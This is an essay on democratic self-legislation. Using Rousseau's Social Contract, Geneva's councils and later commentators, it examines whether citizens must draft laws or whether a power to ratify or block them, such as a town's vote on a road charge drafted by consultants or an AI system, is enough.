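# Democratic self-legislation: must citizens write their own laws, or is the power to refuse them enough?

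## What it means to be the author of a law

Democratic self-legislation is the view that people are free under law only if they are its authors as well as its addressees, the people who must obey it. Laws that others make for them don't meet this condition, even if those laws are wise, mild or few. The view doesn't specify how much someone has to do to count as an author. Citizens may have to write the law, or at least choose what goes into it, or it may be enough that nothing can pass if they refuse.

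### Freedom under coercive law

The view answers a problem about force. A law differs from advice because officials enforce it. A driver who ignores a road charge gets a fine, then a larger fine, and eventually perhaps a visit from a bailiff. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that justice and rights belong to a part of morality where force, or the threat of it, is especially fitting. Immanuel Kant went further and wrote that right and the authority to coerce mean the same thing. *An Introduction to Kant’s Political Philosophy, via Rousseau*, a University of Sussex teaching text, presents the two passages together. If Kant is correct, imagining law without compulsion does not solve the problem, because the result would no longer be law.

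Yet force alone does not create a duty to obey. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau gave the example of a robber who stops a traveller at the edge of a wood with a pistol. The traveller hands over his purse out of prudence, but he would have no duty to give it up if he could keep it. Likewise, if a state can offer its people no reason to obey except its police, they have no duty to obey it.

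In *Between Facts and Norms*, an article looking back on his book of the same name, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1999) described the modern form of the difficulty. Legislatures enact modern law, the state enforces it with threats, and it requires only outward compliance, so the driver may pay the charge while resenting it. But modern citizens, he argued, no longer follow commands without good reasons. Law gives them stable expectations of one another only if they can also accept it as legitimate, so that those who wish to can follow it out of respect.

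Rousseau seeks a form of association that protects each member with the force of all, and in which each person, "while uniting himself with all, may still obey himself alone". His solution is to make the same people both citizens, who share in the sovereign power, and subjects, who live under the laws. Unlike the traveller in the wood, who obeys someone else, a citizen who obeys a law she helped to make is obeying herself, at least in part.

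Somebody usually votes against a law and has to obey it anyway, so it is difficult to call every citizen its author, even "at least in part". Rousseau recognized this difficulty and wrote that majority voting is itself a convention, which everyone must have agreed to at least once. The rest of his reply depends on the general will, his term for what citizens want for all of them alike, as opposed to what each wants for himself.

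Habermas's formula is close to Rousseau's. He holds that legal persons are autonomous only insofar as they can understand themselves, when they exercise their civic rights, as authors of the norms they must obey as addressees. On this wording, people must be able to see themselves as authors, which may demand less than having written the laws. Habermas also thought that political theory had never spelled out this intuition quite convincingly.

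Two well-known approaches to the problem put much less weight on who makes the law. Berlin (1969) described one of them, negative freedom, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. On this view, a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with what she does. Law then always takes away some freedom, and the sensible aim is to limit the loss. Who governs is a separate question from how far government interferes, and Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot might therefore leave his subjects a good deal of freedom while a democracy took it away.

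The other way is to say that people are free when they live under good government. Montesquieu, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), complained that writers had confused the power of the people with their liberty. He took liberty to be the power of doing what we ought to will, and for the individual subject it meant the peace of mind that comes from feeling safe. Only moderate governments supplied it, in his opinion, and democracies were not free by nature. (He is not a pure case. He also held that in a free country legislative power ought to lie with the whole people, who would have to act through representatives.)

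Berlin distrusted the more ambitious versions of this second idea. He allowed that one may sometimes coerce a person for her own good. But he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that she is therefore not coerced, because her rational self has willed it. Defenders of self-legislation risk the same charge. A citizen who is told that a law is his own work, but cannot think of anything he did towards it, has good reason to suspect a trick. It therefore matters what a citizen has to do to count as the author of a law.

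Most of the theory comes from three philosophers. Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) was a citizen of the small republic of Geneva. Kant (1724–1804) read him in Prussia and published his main political writings in the 1790s. Habermas, born in 1929, published the German edition of *Between Facts and Norms* in 1992 and died in March 2026 at 96. His last newspaper essay had appeared the previous November, according to *Jürgen Habermas*, Pensky's (2026) review of a book about his public life.

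### The tasks of lawmaking

Suppose a town must set a charge for driving into its centre. This involves several different jobs. Someone proposes the charge, putting it on the agenda this year rather than next, and in preference to a bus lane or a ban on lorries. Someone drafts it, choosing the amount, the hours, the boundary and the exemptions (for nurses on night shifts, say, or people who live inside the boundary). People debate the draft, which has little point unless someone can change it afterwards. People then decide whether to adopt it, usually by voting. Years later, when the traffic has gone or the charge has turned out badly, someone may or may not repeal it.

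These jobs are easy to divide among different people. In many countries civil servants draft laws, ministers propose them, and a parliament debates and decides. People tend to forget repeal. It requires a new decision, although getting rid of a law can look like simply refusing it, and whoever controls what comes to a vote controls whether repeal is ever considered. Montesquieu counted amending and abolishing old laws as part of the legislative power, together with enacting new ones.

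"Author" could mean whoever performs all of these tasks, or whoever performs the decisive one, the vote without which there is no law. Whether a power to refuse is enough depends on which definition we use. When townspeople vote on a stranger's finished draft, they are at most its judges under the first definition, but under the second they are full legislators and the stranger is a kind of clerk.

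Ordinary usage gives some support to each side. A woman who signs a will that her solicitor drafted has made her will, though she may not have written any of it. A man who clicks "accept" on a phone company's terms has also made a decision, and the terms do not bind him until he makes it, yet nobody would call him their author. Both simply say yes, but the woman also told the solicitor what she wanted, could send the draft back, and can revoke the will next week. If those powers are what make the will hers, then the "decisive task" account owes its plausibility to tasks it leaves out. Its defenders can reply that the important difference is the phone customer's lack of a tolerable alternative, and that a town that can live with its present rules is better placed than he is.

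Some readers of Rousseau also support the account that requires only the decisive task. Spector (2024), in *Rousseau's Case against Democracy*, argues that Rousseau wanted self-legislation without self-government, by which she means the people running public affairs directly. On her reading, the people properly participate by ratifying laws, and they are sovereign when they approve or refuse them. She adds that the people should appoint and dismiss those who govern whenever they please, which is more than a power to refuse laws.

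In one passage, Rousseau seems to grant the veto even more, but the passage is about accepting or rejecting a government, and nothing follows directly about who should write the laws. He was arguing against the idea that a people can hand itself over to a king for good. An arbitrary government could be legitimate, he wrote, only if the people in every generation could accept or reject it, and it would then no longer be arbitrary.

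Habermas supports those who want citizens to do more than refuse laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his early objection to theories that base legitimacy on citizens periodically approving or disapproving of what leaders have done. These theories treat people's preferences as fixed, so they give no role to public argument, which might change what people want before they vote.

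### Ratification power and blocking power

The veto-only role reduces the citizens' share in lawmaking to a minimum. An outside drafter writes the town's bill, and the residents cannot make their own proposals, amend the bill, or demand one on another subject. They can only refuse it, in which case the town's existing rules stay in force.

Montesquieu drew the same line in the eighteenth century. He defined the power of resolving as the right to ordain something on one's own authority or to amend what others have ordained, and the power of rejecting as the right to annul someone else's resolution, as the tribunes could at Rome. He gave only the power of rejecting to the king, who needed it to defend his office, and to the hereditary nobles on matters such as taxation, where someone might gain a great deal by corrupting them. He warned that liberty would be lost if the king took part in resolving.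 The town reverses this arrangement by giving its residents the defensive power that Montesquieu set aside for people he did not trust to make the law, and giving the drafter the power of resolving.

The power to refuse laws takes two forms. With ratification power, a measure becomes law only if citizens vote for it. With blocking power, it becomes law unless enough citizens act to stop it. In the town, ratification would mean a ballot on the finished bill, and the charge would start only if most voters backed it. Under blocking power, the drafter would publish the bill and set a deadline, and the charge would start unless enough residents signed an objection by then.

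Montesquieu observed that someone who may reject a law may also approve it, but that his approval only declares that he does not intend to use his veto. This is about right for a king whose ministers read every bill. Refusing a bill takes him almost no effort, so the same bills pass whether he signs them or lets the deadline for refusing them pass.

But in a town full of people with jobs, many residents will never hear of the bill, and those who dislike it have to find one another before they can gather enough signatures to block it. If most residents mildly dislike the charge but nobody acts, it takes effect under blocking power but not under ratification power, even though opinion in the town is the same.

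The two forms also give different grounds for calling the residents authors. Citizens who ratify a law have done something, however small, whereas those who leave a law unblocked have only failed to act. That omission may express agreement, but it may equally come from ignorance, or from a correct guess that one more signature would change nothing. If authorship requires an act, blocking power seems at first unlikely to provide it.

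Under ratification, a few enthusiasts can pass a bill if only the votes cast count and everyone else stays at home. Under either form, residents cannot on their own repeal a law they approved or failed to reject, because repeal needs a new bill, which only the drafter can write.

The drafter, unspecified so far, might be a firm of transport consultants from the capital or an AI system that takes in traffic counts and survey answers and produces a bill. The choice matters because drafting a road charge is only partly technical work. Berlin wrote that where people agree about ends, the only questions left concern means, and these can be "settled by experts or machines". Where to put the town's cameras is a question of this kind. But whether a cleaner who drives in at five in the morning should pay as much as a shopper at noon is a disagreement about ends, and once the bill has a table of charges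 in it, the drafter has settled that disagreement for the purposes of the vote. Montesquieu remarked that the inhabitants of a town know its wants and interests much better than those of other places. That counts against any outside drafter, though how heavily depends on how much the drafter can learn from a distance.

The residents have the same legal powers whether the consultants or the AI system drafts the charge. If the power to refuse the charge makes them its authors when the consultants draft it, the same should be true when the AI system does, unless something about an AI drafter changes the case. Anyone who thinks this power is too little with the AI system should explain why it would be enough with the consultants.

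## Rousseau on why those who obey the law must vote on it

Rousseau, in *On the Social Contract*, held that a law binds people only if they have voted for it in person, in an assembly. He also held that somebody else should write the laws, at least at the founding of a state. People who think the power to refuse laws is enough can therefore quote him, as can people who think it is far too little. Which side he supports depends on why he thought the vote mattered.

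### The compact

Rousseau argues that people live without a state until they face dangers that none of them can meet alone, and then they have to pool their strength. But each man relies on his strength and liberty to stay alive, so handing them over looks reckless. In Book I, chapter 6 (I.6), Rousseau therefore asks how each person can unite with others, still obey only himself, and stay "as free as before". *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022), an article that compares his drafts, notes that he added the words about obeying only oneself when he revised an unpublished version, the Geneva Manuscript.

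His solution sounds like the opposite of freedom. Each member gives himself, with all his rights, to the whole community. Rousseau thinks this is safe because everybody does it. The terms are the same for all, so nobody gains by making them harsh. Nobody may hold back a private right, since no common judge could settle a dispute about it between him and the public, and he would soon claim to be his own judge in everything. And someone who gives himself to all gives himself to no one in particular, because he acquires over every other member the same right that he grants them over himself. (In II.4 he softens this a little. Members give up only what the community needs, though the sovereign, meaning the assembled people, decides how much that is.)

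The member escapes dependence on a particular person, a master or patron whose moods he has to study. This is probably the best reading of the notorious remark in I.7 that the community will force anyone who disobeys the general will "to be free". On this reading, the community holds him to terms that keep everyone, including him, from having a master. Berlin's complaint about impersonation still applies if he had no part in making those terms.

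"As free as before" must mean free in a different way, and in I.8 Rousseau lists what changes. A man loses his natural liberty, an unlimited right to anything that tempts him and that he can get. He gains civil liberty, which the general will limits, and secure property in place of mere possession. He also gains moral liberty, because, Rousseau says, following appetite alone is slavery and obeying a law one has set for oneself is freedom. Rousseau then drops the subject, saying that the philosophical meaning of liberty is not his concern here. It is a little odd that he treats the point as an aside, since so much later theory depends on it. Most of the argument is also missing. A man who resolves to stop drinking, and stops, is obeying his own rule, but a rule made by several thousand people is not obviously his own in that way.

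### Rules for everyone

A law, according to II.6, is a decision that the whole people makes about the whole people. It must be general in two ways. Everyone takes part in making it, and it deals with subjects as a body and with actions in the abstract. The people may use a law to create privileges, to sort citizens into classes with qualifications for each, or even to set up a hereditary monarchy, but not to name who gets the privileges, who belongs to each class or which family will rule. Those choices are decrees, which are the business of government. Rousseau says that when the Athenians voted honours to one man and penalties to another, they were acting as magistrates and no longer had a general will in the strict sense.

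Requiring laws to be general affects voters' motives. Each voter has to live under whatever he imposes on the rest, so he thinks of himself when he votes for all. A resident who votes for a five-pound road charge on every driver is voting to pay it herself whenever she drives. If the ballot instead made one named family pay for the whole scheme, only kindness or shame would stop her from supporting it. Rousseau thought that under a general rule, self-interest would do much to make the law just, even if the voters weren't saints.

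*Three General Wills in Rousseau* gives the example of a community that needs a turnpike and has to pay for it. Everyone would like to use the road free at the others' expense, but would also accept an equal share of the cost if that were the only way to get it. When Citizen Jones proposes that she alone should travel free, everyone else votes no, and the same happens when Citizen Perez tries it. The selfish wishes cancel out, leaving the wish everyone shares, for a fair division of the cost. This is one way to make sense of Rousseau's puzzling claim in II.3 that the general will is what is left when one removes from private wills the "pluses and minuses" that cancel each other.

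Rousseau's argument works only if nobody forms a coalition. According to the article, under simple majority rule the first proposal to let most people travel free would pass. This is a serious gap because Rousseau allows laws that create classes, and a majority can describe a class it doesn't belong to. For example, a law that charges double to everyone who drives in before six in the morning names nobody, but in a town where most people start work at nine, it falls on cleaners and bakers.

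Rousseau answers in II.4 that the sovereign never has the right to burden one subject more than another, so a rule like this would be an abuse and not a true act of the general will. He also wants conditions that make such rules less likely: no factions, or failing that many small ones, and no citizen rich enough to buy another or poor enough to have to sell himself. But he provides no court or second chamber to strike the rule down. According to Spector, the republican philosopher Philip Pettit complains that Rousseau took no stand against the tyranny of the majority. It is hard to disagree, since Rousseau denies in I.7 that the sovereign needs to give its subjects any guarantee.

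Generality does at least explain why the people who obey a law must be the ones who vote on it. The limited protection it offers comes from voters bearing the burdens they impose. A drafter who lives in the capital can write a general rule for the town's drivers and never pay anything under it.

### Why nobody else can cast the vote

Rousseau also rejects choosing deputies who live in the town. He argues in II.1 that a people can transfer power but not will. It can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because nobody can bind his will for the future. Rousseau concludes that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people.

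Rousseau concludes in III.15 that parliamentary deputies are the people's stewards and can settle nothing finally. Any law that the people has not ratified in person is void. He says the English think they are free, but are free only while they are electing members of Parliament and are slaves afterwards. The people can and should have representatives in government, however, because government only applies force to carry out the law. Rousseau replies to readers who think popular assemblies a fantasy in any sizeable state that Rome had 400,000 citizens fit to bear arms and seldom let many weeks pass without assembling them. Even so, he admits that he does not see how a modern people could keep its rights unless its city was very small.

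Scholars disagree about why Rousseau objects to lawmaking by deputies. Joshua Cohen, in a book on Rousseau, thinks the worry is that deputies are unreliable. They tend to drift towards their own interests, so direct lawmaking protects popular sovereignty over time. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, replies that this reading is too weak, because Rousseau writes that deputies *cannot* be representatives, not just that they may prove bad ones. On Hatch's reading, a deputy's will is a different will from the people's, however well the two agree. Hatch gives the example of a couple who share an idea of what is good for their household. One of them acts on that idea by replacing the television without telling the other. Even if the choice is excellent and the other later approves of it, the couple didn't decide it together.

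If the only trouble with deputies is that they drift, then someone who never drifted could take over, and the vote would become a formality. On Hatch's reading, even a perfectly reliable deputy or drafter could not replace the citizens' vote. I.6 and III.15 seem to me to favour Hatch, but Rousseau also cared about reliability. In II.1 he adds that a private will may agree with the general will for a while but not dependably.

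In his later *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, Rousseau accepts deputies in a large country, which seems like a retreat. Hatch argues that it is a small one, because the Polish deputies must vote as their constituents instruct them and so don't make the decision themselves.

### The voter who loses

Suppose the town adopts its road charge by 6,000 votes to 4,000. The 4,000 now have to pay a charge they voted against, so how are they obeying only themselves?

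In IV.2, Rousseau rejects the question of how outvoted citizens can be free under laws they opposed. He argues that each citizen, having once agreed to majority voting, has consented even to the laws that pass in spite of him. He also says that citizens vote on whether a proposal fits the general will, which is each citizen's own will as a citizen, rather than on whether they like it. Counting the votes shows what the general will is, so a citizen who is outvoted was mistaken about it. If his opinion had won, he would have done something other than what he willed, and in that case he would not have been free.

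A person can lose a vote and still get what she wanted. Suppose a club treasurer wants the cheapest sound roof for the clubhouse and votes for one builder, but the rest of the committee correctly chooses another who will provide it. Similarly, if citizens really do want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it, those who are outvoted need not be submitting to someone else's will.

The details are harder to defend. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* cites the philosopher Christopher Bertram's objection that if my opinion had won, the count would have shown that it *was* the general will, so I could hardly have been unfree. One can press this further. If the count settles what the general will is, the 4,000 had nothing to be mistaken about when they voted. But if the count only tracks a fact about the common good, the 6,000 may be the ones who got it wrong.

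Rousseau concedes more to the second possibility than the famous passage suggests. In II.3 he says that a people is often misled. In IV.2 he adds that his answer assumes the majority still has all the characteristics of the general will, and that once it loses them nobody is free, whichever side they take. So a resident who believes that the 6,000 voted to push the cost onto early-morning drivers doesn't have to admit to any mistake, though Rousseau names nobody who could rule on whether she is right. He also wanted majorities to be closer to unanimity on graver questions, and thought a majority of one suited urgent business better than it suited laws.

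Some philosophers have tried to support Rousseau with a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the next generation. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of finding it. The majority among 101 such voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority among 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. So an outvoted citizen who wants only the right answer has good reason to think she was wrong. The theorem also fits Rousseau's dislike of factions, because people who vote as a bloc count as only one independent opinion. But if voters are more often wrong than right, with a 45 per cent chance each, a large electorate is almost certain to choose badly.

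A worse problem, I think, is that if a loser obeys herself because the majority found what she really wanted, she would equally obey herself if a wise official had found it without a vote. Hatch makes this point against readings that define the general will by the common good alone. Such readings can explain why a law is good for me, but not why I had to take part in making it.

Hatch's own proposal is that the general will is a capacity that citizens share, as the judges of a supreme court share the power to decide cases. No judge can use part of that power alone. On this account, a will needs an aim and a way of deciding how to pursue it. The general will's aim is the common good, and citizens decide how to pursue it by deliberating and voting. Whether the result is *mine* depends on how I took part. Two people who play a melody together can each say that they are playing it, provided that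 each is able to play, uses that ability, and knows what they are doing together. I lose nothing by changing my tempo to stay with you, because I wanted us to play it well. A voter can likewise treat her vote as her part in the town's decision. If she instead treats it as a bid to get her way, she has what Hatch calls a shareholder's freedom, a very small stake in a decision that other people control. People who don't take part at all are not authors in any sense.

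I think this is the best defence of IV.2, and it makes the answer depend on the loser's attitude. A resident who cared more about deciding together than about winning can say without deceiving herself that the charge is partly her doing. A resident who simply wanted no charge can say this only in a weak sense, if at all, yet she must pay the same amount. Rousseau saw the difficulty, since he wanted institutions that would change people's nature until each felt himself to be part of a whole. Without that change, we can honestly tell the losing side only that they had an equal vote under a rule they are supposed to have accepted. That may be a good reason to pay the charge, but it is not quite the same as obeying oneself. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff later concluded that majority rule and autonomy cannot be reconciled.

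### The lawgiver

In II.6, Rousseau writes that the people subject to the laws ought to be their author, but he almost immediately asks how a "blind multitude" could manage anything as difficult as a system of legislation. He argues that the people always want what is good for them but often fail to see what it is, so they need a guide.

In II.7 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau describes the ideal lawgiver. He says that finding the best rules for a nation would take a superior intelligence that saw all the human passions but felt none of them. It would have no connection with our nature, yet know it thoroughly. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to concern itself with ours. He concludes that it would take gods to give laws to men. Rousseau had in mind founders like Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, though a modern reader may well think of an AI system.

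Rousseau describes the lawgiver as nearly divine but gives him no power. The lawgiver is neither a magistrate nor part of the sovereign, and his office is not part of the constitution he designs. Rousseau argues that someone who commands the laws must not also command people, or his laws would serve his passions. Lycurgus gave up his throne before he began making laws. Many Greek cities had foreigners draw up their laws, and Rousseau thought his own Geneva had done well by following the practice.

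The passage most relevant to the power to refuse concerns the decemvirs, ten men whom Rome appointed in the fifth century BC to write down its laws. According to Rousseau, they told the people that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent, and urged the Romans to be authors of the laws that were to create their happiness. He adds that the person who drafts the laws has no right to legislate, and that the people could not give that right away even if they wished to. Only the general will can bind individuals, he argues, and nobody can be sure that one man's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely.

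The decemvirs had written those laws, so when they invited the Romans to be the authors, they can only have been inviting them to approve a text. In the chapter where Rousseau thinks hardest about drafting, then, "author" means the person whose approval makes a text law, not the person who drafts it. This strongly supports the view that the power to ratify is enough. The passage also seems deliberate. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* reports that he added it to the published book. In the Geneva Manuscript, the people learned what the general will was only through the lawgiver's laws, so they had nothing to judge those laws by. The article reads the added lines as part of an effort to diminish the lawgiver's role.

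The Roman historian Livy gives an older and fuller account of the same speech in *Ab urbe condita* (translated in 1912). In his version, the decemvirs put up ten tables of laws and tell the citizens to read them, think over each item, discuss it with one another, and raise in public anything that seems superfluous or defective. The aim was for the people to seem to have proposed the laws as well as ratified them. The assembly passed the laws after they had been amended in line with public opinion. Livy was writing some four centuries later and may have tidied the story. But Rousseau includes the vote and omits the comments and amendments, so Livy's Romans, who could get the text changed, have a much better claim to have written their own laws.

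Even the vote may not have been a real test. The lawgiver can't use force or argument, because a people without good laws doesn't yet have the outlook needed to appreciate them. Rousseau says he must therefore "persuade without convincing", which founders have always done by crediting their laws to the gods. A citizen who believes that a god wrote the law is legally free to vote no, but she is unlikely to judge it on its merits. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib objects, in Spector's summary, that this sacrifices the legitimacy the vote was supposed to provide. Bonnie Honig replies that no people has the needed virtues at the start, and that democratic politics has to create such a people. Honig is surely right about foundings, but her point is a poor justification for mystifying people who have been citizens for years.

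II.7 is about foundings, where Rousseau's lawgiver designs a whole system once and then leaves. Rousseau discusses who may propose ordinary laws separately and briefly. But the rule in II.7 that writing a law gives nobody the right to impose it applies to ordinary laws too. It is less certain that a yes-or-no vote is all citizens need. In Hatch's television example, the other partner must at least consent to the idea, and a ratifying vote meets that standard. But Hatch also wants participants to deliberate and to shape the activity they share, and townspeople who receive a finished bill can do little to shape it.

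### Silence

All of this concerns people who vote, but in two places Rousseau also counts silence as consent. In II.1 he writes that the orders of leaders can pass for the general will as long as the sovereign is free to oppose them and doesn't. In that case, he says, we should take universal silence for the people's consent. This sounds much like blocking power.

Rousseau's claim in II.1 that an order can express the general will because nobody opposed it is hard to square with III.15, where a law is void until the people have ratified it in person. One solution is to stress that II.1 is about orders. Leaders have to issue them all the time in carrying out the law, and in II.6 Rousseau denies that anything a man commands on his own initiative is a law. Silence could then let a decree stand, such as the one fixing where the cameras go, while the charge itself would need a vote. I think this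 is what he meant, or should have meant. Some tension remains, because people who stay at home and say nothing have declared nothing, while Rousseau says in II.2 that the general will makes law once declared, and in III.12 that the sovereign can act only when the people are assembled.

The other passage, in III.11, is about old laws. Rousseau says that yesterday's law does not bind today, but that silence implies consent, and we may presume that the sovereign keeps confirming any law it could repeal but doesn't. He needs some such presumption because otherwise each law would lose its authors as the people who had voted for it died. The passage does not conflict with III.15, since the people did ratify these laws once.

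Both passages set a condition. The sovereign must be free to oppose the order and must have the power to repeal the law. Hatch likewise argues that we can read consent into people's silence only because they share a procedure for refusing it. To meet this condition, Rousseau wanted assemblies on fixed dates that nobody could cancel and that needed no summons. Each would open with votes on whether to keep the form of government and whether to keep the people running it. He warned in III.18 that rulers like to exploit a silence they do not allow anyone to break. His example is the decemvirs, who told the Romans to be authors of their own laws but later tried to hold on to power by not letting the assembly meet.

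That condition is a problem for the veto-only role, even in its stronger form. Suppose the residents ratify the road charge. By the standard of II.7, they are its authors that day. Ten years later, most of them want to repeal it but cannot put repeal to a vote. Their silence can't confirm the law, because they have no power to revoke it. The same is true of the older rules that stay in force each time they vote no.

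## Who may propose a law in Rousseau's republic

Rousseau had once praised an arrangement much like the town's. In 1754 he dedicated his *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* to the republic of Geneva, and described the country he would have chosen to be born in. All its citizens would share the right to legislate, since nobody knows better than they do on what terms they should live together. But only the magistrates, the officials who ran the government, could propose a new law. The citizens would be content to approve laws and settle the most important public business "upon the motion of the leaders".

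Rousseau did not want any individual to be able to propose laws at whim, because he believed that self-interested schemes and dangerous innovations had ruined Athens. Citizens would elect magistrates every year. The magistrates would use their right to propose laws sparingly, and the people would be slow to consent, so everyone would have time to remember that age makes laws venerable. This is an argument for making new laws rare, and its strength depends on how good the existing laws are.

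*The Social Contract*, published eight years later, is harder to interpret. At the end of IV.1, Rousseau says that nothing can take away citizens' simple right to vote in every act of sovereignty. He adds that the government always takes great care to reserve for its own members the rights to give an opinion, to propose, to divide a question and to debate. He says the subject would need a separate treatise and drops it. The phrase "takes great care" sounds like suspicion of the government, but he describes only the right to vote as one that citizens cannot lose. He never wrote the treatise, but he came close in a book about his native Geneva.

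### Geneva's councils

Geneva's General Council was the assembly of everyone with political rights. Bennett's doctoral thesis on the city's politics, *Continuity and Conflict* (1995), traces it to the medieval commune. The constitution of 1543 kept the assembly but weakened it, leaving the real powers of sovereignty with smaller councils. By 1578 Genevans were arguing about where sovereignty lay. Most inhabitants had no part in the assembly or the councils. *Reforming Democracy* (2018), an article on Rousseau's advice to the city, cites an estimate of 1,500 citizens among 18,500 people.

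The Small Council, twenty-five men who served for life, ran the city. It and the larger Council of Two Hundred named each other's members. Each year the citizens elected four chief magistrates, the syndics, but had to choose them from the Small Council.

In 1738, after street fighting in Geneva, France, Zurich and Bern mediated a settlement. New laws and taxes now needed the approval of the General Council, which also ratified treaties and elected the syndics. But under Article VI, nothing could go to the General Council until the Small Council of Twenty-five and then the Two Hundred had discussed and approved it. Only the Small Council could call the citizens together. Article VII allowed citizens to make "representations", which were complaints and suggestions submitted to the magistrates. In lawmaking, then, the citizens had the power to ratify and the right to petition.

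Rousseau had a personal reason to study this settlement. In 1762 the Small Council burned *The Social Contract* and his novel *Émile* and ordered his arrest without hearing him. Many citizens protested that this was illegal, but the Council rejected their protests in August 1763. It claimed a "negative right" to decide alone that a representation should go no further. Jean-Robert Tronchin, the city's attorney general, defended the Council in *Letters Written from the Country*. Rousseau, who had by then renounced his citizenship, replied with *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764), available in French on Rousseau Online.

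In the Seventh Letter, Rousseau tells the Genevans that no condition is freer than theirs in law or more servile in practice. He says they are sovereign for four hours a year and subjects the rest of the time. Even in the assembly, they can act only when the magistrates please and speak only when the magistrates question them. He then explains how they came to have so little influence despite their power to refuse any law.

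Part of the answer is that the government rarely needed the citizens' consent, and a veto constrains a government only when it wants something it doesn't already have. The Small Council could not impose new taxes without the citizens' consent, but the citizens could not abolish the taxes that dated from before 1714, which paid for everything short of a war. New laws gave the citizens no more leverage because, as Rousseau remarks, someone who puts himself above the old laws can easily do without new ones.

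The Council also took power in small steps that never came to a vote. A citizen on trial had the right to have a syndic preside. According to Rousseau, the Council began by setting up minor courts for minor business. A syndic presided at first, then a former syndic, then an ordinary councillor, and nobody paid attention. Eventually a councillor presided over the trial of a citizen. When people objected, the Council cited the precedents and said it was changing nothing. Rousseau saw that the Council was bound to win this contest, because it grew stronger whenever it succeeded and lost only time when it failed. The citizens were defending what they already had, so they could lose power but not gain it.

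When a vote took place, the magistrates wrote the question. In 1707 the citizens had won the right to a General Council every five years, but the first one, in 1712, voted to abolish the practice. Nobody had told the voters beforehand what the proposal would be, and they had no time to discuss it. The ballots offered "approval" and "rejection", but the councils had advised rejecting the periodic assemblies, so a voter who wanted to keep them could easily pick the wrong word. Rousseau repeats a story that an official had chosen the words so that either answer would count against the assemblies. He says he doesn't believe it, but he is sure the wording misled many people. The next day some citizens complained that they had meant to reject the advice, not the assemblies, and the magistrates laughed at them.

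The citizens could still refuse to elect magistrates. Rousseau says that the power to reject every candidate on the list is what would matter in the yearly election. But in the Seventh Letter he doubts that this would stop the Small Council, since its defenders already maintained that it was the government even without the syndics, and it could carry on without them. In the Eighth he is more hopeful, and argues that if the citizens reject all the candidates, the councils have to put forward others. In early 1766 the citizens refused to elect any syndics, and after two years and another foreign mediation the Council accepted a compromise. Rejecting candidates therefore achieved more than the Seventh Letter suggests it would, and probably more than rejecting laws could have, because the Council needed new syndics every January but could go for years without a new law.

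### The negative right

In the Eighth Letter, despite this indictment, Rousseau grants the councils much of what they claimed. He divides representations into those that ask for a change in the law and those that complain that someone has broken it. On changes in the law, he says the negative right belongs to the councils "incontestably". He argues that Geneva already has its laws, so the citizens' work as legislators is finished, and that in a small republic the slightest shock can break everything apart. In his view, a citizen who has suggested a new law has done his duty and should trust the magistrates to take it up if it is useful. *Reforming Democracy* reports that in the Ninth Letter he calls the government's exclusive right to initiate laws "very reasonable", because a democracy could hardly survive if each of its members could set the legislature in motion at any time.

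A citizen who complains that officials have broken a law, however, proposes nothing new. The councils approved the law's enforcement when they approved the law, so they have nothing left to approve. If they could dismiss such complaints, they would be judges in their own case. Magistrates accused of breaking the law could settle the matter by denying it, and the laws would then amount to whatever the Small Council wanted. The settlement of 1738 must also have given citizens more than the freedom to hand in a piece of paper, since even despots allow their slaves that much.

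Rousseau suggests two remedies for when Geneva's magistrates ignore a complaint. The companies of the citizen militia could meet separately, vote on whether to support the complaint, and send deputies, so that anyone could count how much of the city supported it. Or Geneva could bring back the periodic General Councils and restrict them to complaints made since the last one. Magistrates who obeyed the law would have nothing to fear from these councils, because there would be no complaints to consider.

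Either remedy would give citizens more than a veto alone. Suppose the town's road charge exempts nurses on night shifts and the operator fines them anyway. On Rousseau's plan, the residents could force the town to decide whether the operator had broken the law, but they still couldn't propose a lower charge.

Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, notes that the editor C.E. Vaughan thought this opposition to popular initiative made the people's legislative power impotent. Rousseau had supplied the argument himself. In the Seventh Letter he admits that a large assembly in which anyone may propose anything will waste time on follies and may commit some, but he asks whether it is a reasonable precaution to let only those with the greatest interest in harming the assembly make proposals. Early in the Eighth he observes that two rules were enough to keep the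 General Council completely dependent: only the Small Council could summon it, and nothing could come before it without the Small Council's approval. A few pages later he accepts the second rule for new laws.

The concession may be partly tactical. The citizens' legal case rested on the 1738 settlement, so they could hardly insist on its Article VII while attacking Article VI. Rousseau warned them that if they let anyone remove a single stone, the whole vault would fall on them. But tactics can't explain all of it, because he had said much the same in 1754, when he had no case to win.

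### Gatekeepers or framers

Two political theorists debated these passages in the *American Political Science Review*. In *Rousseau on Agenda-Setting and Majority Rule*, Putterman (2003) argued against critics who think that Rousseau quietly gives power to an elite, which decides everything in advance and leaves a passive majority to approve its decisions. Putterman accepted that Rousseau gives representatives the right to initiate laws, but denied that this undermines the people's sovereignty or weakens their self-rule.

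Scott (2005), in *Rousseau's Anti–Agenda-Setting Agenda and Contemporary Democratic Theory*, replied that Putterman had mistaken what Rousseau regarded as the most important danger to self-legislation for a solution. In Scott's view, the sovereign people never delegate the power to initiate laws. Scott argues that Rousseau also anticipated the resulting problem of how an assembly can reach a stable decision if nobody controls the agenda.

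In the same volume, Putterman (2005), in *Rousseau on the People as Legislative Gatekeepers, Not Framers*, withdrew his earlier claim that the sovereign is barred from legislating, and allowed the people a right to take part in setting an agenda that others draw up. He still maintained that laws must reflect the people's will, but that this doesn't require the people to write them. In his view, it matters more that the majority is free to check those who do.

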